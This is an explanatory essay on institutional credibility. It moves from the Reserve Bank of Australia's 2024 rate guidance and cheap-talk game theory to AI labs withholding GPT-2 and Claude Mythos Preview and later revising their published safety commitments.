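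The RBA had also backed the date with bond purchases. From March 2020 it bought government bonds to hold down the yield on those with about three years to run, and by late 2020 its target was the bond maturing in April 2024. Holding that yield at 0.1% made little sense unless the cash rate was going to stay near 0.1% until then, so it was reasonable to hear "2024" as a commitment. The bank abandoned the yield target in November 2021, after the market pushed the yield above it.

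Lowe's explanation that people missed the caveats also leaves out the bank's reasons for not stressing them. The Reserve Bank of Australia concedes in its review that the Board considered describing the uncertainty more fully but worried that this would "muddy" the message and weaken its effect. The bank did not say publicly what it would do if the economy recovered faster than expected. The guidance helped the economy more if people felt sure of it, so the bank had a motive to let its forecast sound firmer than it was.

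Professional investors were harder to convince. In February 2021, the month the bank adopted the 2024 date, interest-rate swap prices began to reflect a possible rise before that year. Households had less reason to follow those prices, and many seem to have believed the date.

### Forecasts and commitments

Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, distinguish two things a central bank may mean when it says rates will stay low. Delphic guidance, named after the Greek oracle, is a forecast of what the bank will probably do, given how it expects the economy to develop. Odyssean guidance is a commitment to keep rates low even after the economy has recovered enough to justify raising them. It is named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. People who expect the boom that such a commitment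 would later cause have reason to spend more now.

Odyssean guidance is time-inconsistent in the same way as the promises of low inflation that Barro and Gordon studied. By the time the recovery arrives, the promise has already had its effect, and the bank would rather raise rates but for the damage to its reputation.

The same words can be heard as a forecast or a promise. In January 2012 the Fed said that it expected to keep rates exceptionally low until "late 2014", and economists argued about which it meant, even though Charles Evans, who co-wrote the paper, attended the meetings. Outsiders cannot tell while the economy behaves as expected, because a correct forecast and a kept promise produce the same interest rates. They find out only when the economy departs from expectations, as Australia's did in 2022.

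How people react to a missed date depends on whether they heard a forecast or a promise. A listener who heard a forecast might start by giving the bank a 50% chance of being a good forecaster. If events that a good forecaster calls unlikely happen 20% of the time, and those a poor one calls unlikely happen 50% of the time, one miss should lower that chance to about 29%, a moderate loss of faith in the bank's competence. But someone who heard a promise has seen a clear breach, and in Barro's model of hidden types, one clear breach ends all belief that the bank is committed. Many Australians judged the RBA's missed forecast as a broken promise.

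Campbell and colleagues also found that professional forecasters tended to hear the Fed's guidance as a forecast. Between 1994 and 2007, when a Fed statement unexpectedly pointed to higher rates, forecasters predicted lower unemployment and higher inflation. Higher rates should have the opposite effects, so the forecasters must have thought the Fed was raising rates because it knew something good about the economy. A bank that promises low rates in a slump therefore faces a further problem, because listeners may conclude that the outlook is worse than they thought and spend less.

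Evans proposed guidance that the Fed would keep its rate at zero until unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. Anyone could check whether either threshold had released the Fed from this commitment, whereas the word "sustainably" in the Reserve Bank of Australia's guidance left the judgement to the bank. The bank now thinks it should have simply promised not to raise rates until inflation was between 2 and 3%, and given a shorter or vaguer timeframe or none.

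The Federal Reserve also made a forecasting error in 2021. Early that year, the typical member of its rate-setting committee expected no rate rise until after 2023, and from April the Fed's statements attributed the rise in inflation largely to "transitory" factors. Its chairman, Jerome Powell, suggested retiring the word that November. The Fed began raising rates in March 2022, and consumer price inflation passed 9% in June. Because "transitory" had no date attached, its defenders could still say, when inflation fell to about 3% in mid-2023, that the forecast had been right but too early. The error also harmed individual Americans less directly, because most of them had fixed-rate mortgages and the word gave no guidance on when to borrow.

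### What an exaggerating speaker can still convey

A central bank that wants people to expect low rates has a reason to skew its forecasts, and its listeners may know this. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a speaker can still convey by talk alone.

In the simplest version of their model, the truth is a number t between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The speaker knows t and sends a message. The audience then settles on an estimate y. The audience wants y to match t, while the speaker wants it to be higher by a fixed bias b, which the audience knows:

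audience's loss = (y − t)²

speaker's loss = (y − t − b)²

Suppose a speaker wants listeners to believe a number that is higher than the one the speaker saw by b = 0.05. If listeners believed exact numbers, a speaker who saw 0.60 would announce 0.65. Listeners would learn to subtract 0.05, the speaker would then announce 0.70, and so on, until exact numbers meant nothing.

Vaguer messages can survive. Suppose the speaker says only "low", "medium" or "high", and the audience takes the midpoint of whichever range it hears. If the truth lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges, the speaker must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would start to use its favourite on both sides of the line. This requires the boundary plus b to lie halfway between the two midpoints. A few lines of algebra, which Utgoff (2005) gives in *Credible Signaling in the "Letter of Recommendation" Game*,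 turn this condition into a simple rule:

length of the next range up = length of this range + 4b

With b = 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length x, three ranges fill the line when x + (x + 0.2) + (x + 0.4) = 1, so x is about 0.13. "Low" then covers 0 to 0.13, "medium" 0.13 to 0.47, and "high" 0.47 to 1. Four ranges would need 4x + 1.2 = 1, which makes x negative, so there can be at most three messages.

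A speaker who sees 0.40 would like the audience to believe 0.45. Saying "medium" leads the audience to estimate 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, but saying "high" leads it to estimate 0.73, which is 0.28 too high, so the speaker truthfully says "medium". The range for "high" is four times as wide as the range for "low", which discourages exaggeration but also makes "high" less informative. An AI lab that people suspect of exaggerating its models' abilities is in a similar position. Its audience can take "this model is nothing special" almost literally, but "this model is extraordinary" might describe anything from a decent improvement to a historic one.

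Even so, the three messages reduce the audience's average squared error from 0.083 with no message to 0.016. At a bias of 0.1, only two messages are possible, one for true values below 0.3 and one for those above. At 0.25, the lower range disappears, and the messages convey no information.

The speaker doesn't gain from its bias, because listeners allow for it and their estimates are correct on average. The bias only makes the speaker's statements vaguer. The speaker's average loss is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if it could commit to reporting the exact truth. A speaker with a known bias would therefore benefit from having someone check its statements.

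An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the model explains that another outcome is always possible, which game theorists call babbling. If the audience ignores everything the speaker says, the speaker has no reason to choose its words with care, and the audience is then right to ignore them. Complete disbelief can therefore persist even when the bias is small and both sides would do better if the audience listened.

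*Cheap Talk and the Fed* (Stein, 1989) applied the model to the Federal Reserve. Because the Fed wants to influence what people expect, it cannot credibly announce its exact goals, but it can credibly give ranges. On Stein's account, the vague Fed statements that critics had taken for evasion may be the most informative ones that people would believe.

The arrangement is vulnerable if the speaker invents a new message. A speaker expected to say "medium" could instead announce a slightly higher range. Haubrich (1995), in *Vagueness, Credibility, and Government Policy*, relays an objection from another economist, Conlon, that if small changes in wording produce only small changes in belief, the speaker will keep adjusting the wording and the arrangement will collapse. The arrangement holds only if listeners react sharply to unfamiliar wording, and real listeners may not.

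The model fits the Australian case only in part. It explains why investors might discount a precise date from a bank that wanted them to expect low rates. But it assumes that everyone knows the speaker's bias, and a family choosing a mortgage may never have considered that the RBA gained from being believed. The model also covers only cheap talk, whereas the RBA backed its guidance by buying bonds.

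Gáti and Handlan (2025), in *Reputation for Confidence*, explain why a central bank might be vague without meaning to mislead. In their model, the public gives an announcement more weight the surer it thinks the bank is, but it can misjudge how sure the bank is. Suppose people should move halfway from their old view to the bank's forecast, but they overestimate the bank's confidence and move nine-tenths of the way. Publishing the exact number then moves them too far. Exact disclosure works only if the public judges the bank's confidence correctly, and the reaction to "2024" suggests that many Australians overestimated it.

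Fed staff have drafted between two and nine alternative statements before each meeting, and Gáti and Handlan used these drafts to test the model. They measured the Fed's confidence by how rarely its officials used words of uncertainty in their meetings, and found that the drafting was more precise when confidence was high. The Fed adjusted less to how confident newspapers made it seem than it should have under the model.

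Precise guidance can also unsettle markets. Wake Forest University's *New economic research suggests less can be more in Federal Reserve announcements* (2026) describes a study of three decades of Fed announcements, which found that markets reacted more strongly to news when guidance was more precise.

### What people infer from a bank's actions

People also watch what a central bank does. In March 2021, about a year before the Fed, Brazil's central bank began to raise rates and warned that people might stop expecting inflation to return to normal. In *Monetary policy without an anchor*, Bocola, Dovis and colleagues ask why Brazil hurried while the Fed could wait. In their model, a central bank is either a hawk, which cares a great deal about inflation, or a dove, which cares less. The public can't see which type it is and has to infer it from the rates the bank sets.

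A bank has much more to gain from raising rates early, and much more to lose from waiting, when its reputation is uncertain. Suppose a hawk is twice as likely as a dove to raise rates early, and a dove is twice as likely as a hawk to delay. An early rise then lifts a 50% belief that the bank is a hawk to 67%, but lifts a 95% belief only to 97%. A delay lowers the 50% belief to 33%, but lowers the 95% belief only to 90%.

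Bocola and colleagues looked for this difference in the hours around rate decisions.

When Brazil's central bank raised its rate by one percentage point more than markets expected, the inflation rate implied by bond prices for five to ten years ahead fell by 0.48 percentage points, and economists' forecasts for four years ahead fell by 0.18. Long-run expectations appeared more firmly anchored in the other economies that Bocola and colleagues studied, including the United States. They also cite work by Nakamura, Riblier and Steinsson, who found that more credible central banks raised rates less aggressively after the pandemic. This is a correlation, and less trusted banks may also have raised rates early because their currencies are often weaker.

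Brazil's long-run inflation expectations rose only modestly during the pandemic, and Bocola and colleagues think this was because the central bank acted. Steady expectations may therefore mean that people trust a central bank whatever it does, or that they trust it only as long as it keeps showing that it will act.

### What the banks lost

Long-run inflation expectations in advanced economies stayed anchored through the volatile years, as Caravello, Carrasco and Martínez-Bruera (2025) note in *Reassessing Central Bank Reputation*. The missed forecasts of 2021 did not destroy the belief that central banks would eventually bring inflation down, unlike the Fed's abandoned campaigns against inflation in the 1970s.

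Long-run inflation expectations can stay steady while people lose confidence that a central bank will fight inflation hard when doing so raises unemployment. Caravello and colleagues measured this confidence in the Fed by comparing individual forecasters. If forecasters think the Fed will fight hard, those who predict more inflation should also predict a weaker economy. The measure has a correlation of only 0.05 with long-run inflation expectations, so steady expectations are almost no evidence of this confidence. Confidence grows when the Fed raises rates by more than people expected. In their model, a bank with a very tough reputation does best to raise rates by less than people expect and lose some of that reputation. A trusted bank that delays raising rates may therefore be giving up credibility it can do without.

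In Australia, the bank's standing and its guidance about dates suffered. CEDA's *The curious case of RBA forward guidance* (2022) observes that attacks on the bank's credibility strengthened calls for an independent review. The government had announced one in July 2022, the first since the bank's current approach to policy began in the 1990s, according to the RBA Review (2023). The government did not extend Lowe's term, and he left when it ended in September 2023.

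Investors kept listening to the Reserve Bank of Australia. The bank reports that markets anticipated its later rate rises fairly well, though this is its own assessment and covers only a few months. It has returned to general, short-term guidance without dates, but has not ruled out stronger guidance if rates fall to zero again. Households that remember its guidance about 2024 may then discount what it says, just when the bank most needs them to believe it.

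The RBA could have kept to its guidance by waiting until 2024 to raise rates. But Australian inflation reached 7.8% at the end of 2022. The bank had spent three decades building the public's belief in its 2 to 3% inflation target, and waiting would have put that belief at risk.

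## Models described as too dangerous to release, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. Each lab declined to release its model to the public because people might misuse it. Dario Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's announcement and was running Anthropic when it made its own. No known disaster followed either announcement, and critics accuse the labs of raising false alarms.

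### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue a prompt with a page or more of mostly coherent prose. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce abuse and spam, so it released only a version about a twelfth of the size.

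OpenAI hedged this warning by calling the decision an experiment, writing that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledging that other researchers could reproduce the model. The phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from the media coverage that The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes, not from OpenAI's post.

Researchers disagreed about the decision, and the same magazine published a defence of it, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. EFF, an American digital-rights group, did not say whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to "hinting about dangers without backing them up". Others accused the company of seeking hype, a charge that a former OpenAI intern examined in *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (KDnuggets, 2019).

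As MIT Technology Review noted, OpenAI changed its stance in May and adopted a "staged release" of successively larger versions. It released the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported what OpenAI had learned in the nine months before that release. Its staff had watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse, and the people discussing it showed little technical skill. The team thought that press attention to OpenAI's own announcement had prompted the discussion. It could not rule out misuse by governments, which are harder to observe.

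GPT-2 could deceive people. In a Cornell University study that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, however. Another OpenAI partner showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for their causes.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was weak evidence about the full model, because until then the public had been able to use only smaller versions. But the largest of these was nearly as convincing, scoring 6.72 out of 10 for credibility against 6.91 for the full model.

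### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's warning seven years later concerned computer security and was easier to test. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find zero-day vulnerabilities (previously unknown flaws) in every major operating system and web browser, and could write exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack. Given flaws already found in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous model had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

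Software makers had not yet patched more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. The researchers instead published cryptographic hashes of some of their reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and writing a different document with the same code is practically impossible. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that it existed in April, but the hash cannot show that the flaw was serious.

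Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Mythos Preview, that its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model. Its overall conclusion was that "catastrophic risks remain low". Anyone who took the announcement as a prediction of catastrophe was therefore reading more into it than Anthropic had written.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* gave Claude Mythos to organisations that could use it to repair important software. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it added about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

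Outsiders confirmed much of what Anthropic had reported about attacks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute described a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it expected to take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

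Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security tests in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The tests mostly measure how well a model writes exploits.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model. Epoch AI points out that a surge in spending on finding flaws could explain part of such increases. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, which is heavily audited and had already been scanned by other AI tools, and it raised four false positives.

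In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The curl result gives his denial some support, but it does not address the finding that concerned Anthropic most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were worried by the model's ability to build complete attacks.

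On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. The public had little way of knowing whether the safeguards had improved that quickly or Anthropic had lowered its standard.

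In July, stronger evidence emerged of Mythos Preview's abilities. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding the attack. The model found it with one researcher in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. They had reason to defend their own work, so the withdrawal is good evidence that the attack was real. But nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack demonstrates the model's ability without establishing how much harm a public release in April would have caused.

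### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic had reported 530 such flaws in open-source software, and the maintainers, who are often volunteers, had patched 75 of them.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public ledger since then. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), he counted 202 fixes for 26,153 findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes for 37,966 findings by November.

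That is a rate of about 0.6%, but the total includes everything the models flagged, whether or not a person had checked it. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the number that people had reviewed at about 6,000 of more than 29,000. Maintainers had fixed 3% of the 7,349 findings that Anthropic had made public by November. They had already patched 14% of the serious flaws it had reported by May. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

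The ledger gives better reason to doubt how serious the flaws were. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that security contractors hired by Anthropic had agreed exactly with 89% of the model's severity ratings. But Garrity found that among flaws the maintainers had also rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own code, but a gap that wide suggests Claude rated the flaws too severely.

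Few of the flaws have been fixed, partly because some maintainers could not write patches fast enough and asked Anthropic to slow down. Until a flaw is patched, an attacker who also finds it can use it. VulnCheck knew of two flaws Anthropic was credited with finding that attackers had exploited by November.

### The charge of crying wolf

*The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, an essay written after the Mythos announcement, criticizes labs' warnings about their own models without accusing the labs of lying. The lab chooses the evidence and the timing and decides what counts as serious, while outsiders have no neutral test to run. After enough of these warnings, people can no longer tell caution from marketing, and they stop listening even when the danger is real.

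The history of the two models strengthens this argument. Each lab warned about a model and made it, or one much like it, public within months. Neither had named an event that would show its warning was wrong, so it could credit its own caution if nothing happened and point to the warning if something did. Listeners have good reason to discount a warning that no outcome could disprove, especially when the lab may gain attention and customers from it.

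The labs did hedge their warnings. OpenAI predicted that GPT-2 would be used for spam and fake news, so people who describe it as a failed prophecy of catastrophe are wrong. But hedging does more to keep a speaker's record accurate than to keep the audience's trust. Philip Lowe also included caveats in his public statements about Australian interest rates, and borrowers still felt misled.

Defenders of the labs also argue that the warnings were mainly about later models. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that GPT-2 might mark the "early beginnings" of concerns that would grow over time. Scott Alexander defends this kind of warning on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) with the example of a doctor whose patient is trying an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may be unsafe, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and the patient is fine each time. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes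 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had warned only that one of the doses might kill, without predicting which. This is a fair defence, but a doctor who was wrong about the drug could use it too, so the patient needs some way to learn from the safe doses.

The last reply is that precautions prevented the harm. This is possible for GPT-2, but it is hard to argue that they prevented much, because more than five groups had replicated the model by August 2019, though none had yet published a full-size copy. The case is stronger for Mythos Preview, because Mozilla and others repaired hundreds of serious flaws before the public had a comparable model. However, most of the open-source flaws were still unpatched when Fable 5 came out. If precautions prevented attacks on that software, the safeguards on Fable 5 probably did more than the nine-week delay.

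### What ten safe releases should do to a belief

Suppose someone considers two views equally likely, one that each release of a new model carries a 10% chance of disaster and the other that releases carry no danger. Out of 1,000 worlds where the first view is true, about 349 would get through ten releases without a disaster, because 0.9 to the tenth power is about 0.349. All 1,000 worlds where the second view is true would get through too. After seeing ten safe releases, this person should therefore give the first view a chance of 349 in 1,349, or about 26%.

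Uneventful releases do count against the warning, as the sceptics say. But a 26% belief in the warning still implies a 2.6% chance of disaster at the next release. That is about half the original 5%, and few people would board an aeroplane with that chance of crashing.

The result depends heavily on what the warning claimed. The table shows how far belief in each of four versions of the danger should fall from a starting point of 50%.

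| The danger, if it is real | After one safe release | After ten safe releases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of disaster at each release | 9% | practically 0% |
| 10% chance at each release | 47% | 26% |
| 10% chance, but precautions prevent half the disasters | 49% | 37% |
| 0.01% chance at the first release, doubling each time | 50% | 47% |

A prediction of near-certain disaster loses most of its credibility the first time nothing happens. A warning of a 10% risk would lose as much only after 22 safe releases. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic predicted near-certain disaster, so it is wrong to say that events have refuted them.

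The bottom row of the table shows the doctor's view in numbers. Ten safe releases barely change that view, and under it the eleventh carries a 10% risk. But people can defend any warning this way by supposing that the danger starts a little later. To be credible, they would have to say in advance which abilities make a model dangerous, and accept that they were wrong if models with those abilities prove harmless.

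### Advisers who save up trust

It can be a mistake to trust a lab's next warning more just because its earlier statements were accurate. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) explains why.

In Sobel's model, a listener consults the same adviser many times. Each time, the adviser knows which of two things is true and reports one of them. The listener acts on the report and then finds out the truth. The adviser may be a friend, who shares the listener's aims, or an enemy, who wants the listener to get things wrong. One lie exposes an enemy and ends their influence, so the enemy tells the truth until a matter is important enough that lying about it is worth more than all the influence they would lose.

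Honesty is evidence of good character only when a dishonest adviser would have been tempted to lie. Suppose a listener has 100 advisers, half of them friends and half enemies. If they all tell the truth about small matters, then even after ten accurate reports from one adviser, the listener should still think there is a 50% chance that the adviser is a friend. If half the enemies then lie about a bigger matter, 50 friends and 25 enemies will have told the truth, so the listener should raise that estimate to 67% for each of them.

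The HAWK attack and the published hashes are good evidence that Anthropic reports its models' abilities accurately. They are weaker evidence that it would admit a danger if doing so meant losing its lead over a rival. A false report about the attack or the hashes would probably have been exposed within months, so even a dishonest lab would have had reason to tell the truth about them.

In Sobel's model, the listener always discovers a lie, but nobody can prove that a lab exaggerated a 10% risk. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque studied this situation in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), with a model in which even honest advisers sometimes make mistakes. Because a false statement may be an honest mistake, a dishonest adviser loses trust only gradually and can mislead people repeatedly.

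### Evidence from weather warnings

Calculations like these show how people should respond to false alarms. Weather researchers have studied how people actually respond, because forecasters issue many warnings and everyone soon learns whether the storm came.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. When that share was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), deaths were 12 to 29% higher and injuries were 14 to 32% higher. This is strong evidence that false alarms matter, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

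Surveys that asked people directly give a less consistent picture. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) that people took less protective action in counties with more false alarms. But people's impressions of how common false alarms were had no clear relation to the actual rate, so it is hard to explain how the alarms changed their behaviour.

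*Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), by JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but a county's false alarm rate did not predict whether its residents would take protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they would. *Crying Wolf* (1998), by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, had similarly found that earlier false alarms about hurricanes played little part in people's decisions about whether to evacuate.

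Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads, and faced a large penalty if unsalted roads froze. A computer aid advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice to salt proved unnecessary. Slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference to how often participants followed the advice or how well they decided. When participants were also told the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

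Giving a probability helps people see that a warning can be good advice even if it turns out to be a false alarm. If salt costs a sixth as much as the penalty, it is worth spreading whenever the chance of frost is above about 17%. At a 20% chance, a manager should follow every warning, even though four out of five will be false alarms.

People may be less forgiving of AI labs than of weather forecasters, whose warnings they sometimes see come true. Labs could still give probabilities, as forecasters do. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no probability for the harm they feared from releasing GPT-2 or Mythos Preview, so a listener who heard "may be dangerous" as "will be disastrous" had no figure to correct that impression.

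## Safety promises that labs later rewrote

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it noted that its safety framework had not required it to. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards it will apply at each level of model capability. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had rewritten its framework and dropped a promise to hold back models it could not adequately safeguard. Anthropic described this as an update to a document it had always meant to revise, but many people who had taken the promise seriously thought Anthropic had broken it.

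The promise dated from September 2023. That July, OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI, and seven companies had made commitments to the White House. Outsiders have had trouble establishing whether the companies kept any of these promises.

### Eight commitments to the White House

The first seven signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight commitments. Among other things, they agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws and publish what their models can do. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. All of them said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

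Some of the wording, such as "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", is so loose that it is hard to imagine a breach. The first round of commitments, in July, covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time, so a company that never caught up would have had no obligations. For the second round, in September, the White House extended the commitments to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

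In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. Each of the 16 companies got a point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 cases and agreed on 76% of them. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement, and the whole team settled the remaining cases.

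The companies averaged 53%, or 16 of the 30 points. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 scored nothing. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and half scored nothing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with the government.

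A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own. The scoring can also be too generous. Companies whose models produce no audio or images got full marks for labelling such content, and Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

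Even good evidence that a company kept a promise may not show that the promise changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but doing so also helps to sell the models. Keeping a promise that nobody is tempted to break is weak evidence of character, like truthful advice on a small matter from the adviser in Sobel's model. The White House set up no way to monitor the companies, and Wang and colleagues doubt that commitments this general mean much.

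### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

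OpenAI's pledge covered a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023. The South China Morning Post left out those two words, so its readers could easily have expected a fifth of everything OpenAI would acquire until 2027. If a company doubles its computing power every year, a fifth of the original amount is only 2.5% of the total three years later.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never came close to getting even the smaller amount, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One of them said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the last year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike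 wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

OpenAI did not comment to Kahn, so it gave him no reason for any change. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman publicly thanked Leike and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. That approach might explain why the team lost out, but Altman and Brockman did not present it as a revision of the pledge.

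On a strict reading, OpenAI may not have broken the pledge by then. It had promised the computing power to the problem, which it expected many teams to work on, and it had until July 2027 to deliver. But these terms also give people a reason to discount the pledge, because only OpenAI could calculate the amount and nobody could prove a shortfall until the fourth year.

OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it, which may have discouraged staff from warning the public earlier. Altman said that he had not known about this term, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing it. While the term was in force, outsiders could learn little from former employees' silence.

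### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary by the outside research organisation GovAI, also describes this as a commitment to pause.

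Anthropic had two ways to depart from its commitments. Its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, and Anthropic would publish any change before it took effect. Anthropic could also loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would first consult governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible. Ordinary competition was not a listed exception, and a footnote ruled out treating a catastrophic risk as acceptable because other companies' models posed it too.

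By May 2025, Anthropic's safety promise had an escape clause for competition. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including from its own models, and press the American government to act.

The table shows the main changes, drawn largely from the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website.

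| Version | What changed | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A written case that a model is far from the danger threshold replaces fixed tests, and the interval between tests doubles to six months | Fixed tests go out of date, and the shorter interval led to rushed work |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security for model weights no longer has to stop staff who can get access to them | A "minor revision" |
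| 3.0, February 2026 | The promise to pause regardless of what rivals do disappears | Competition, unclear tests and slow governments |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The text now says that Anthropic remains free to pause | A clarification |

The change of May 2025 came in the same month that Anthropic first put the stricter safeguards of its third safety level into effect.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The policy says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, against which it grades itself, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a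 strong argument that the model is safe, or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. Four smaller revisions followed, the last of them version 3.4 in July.

### Why a lab may not want to pause alone

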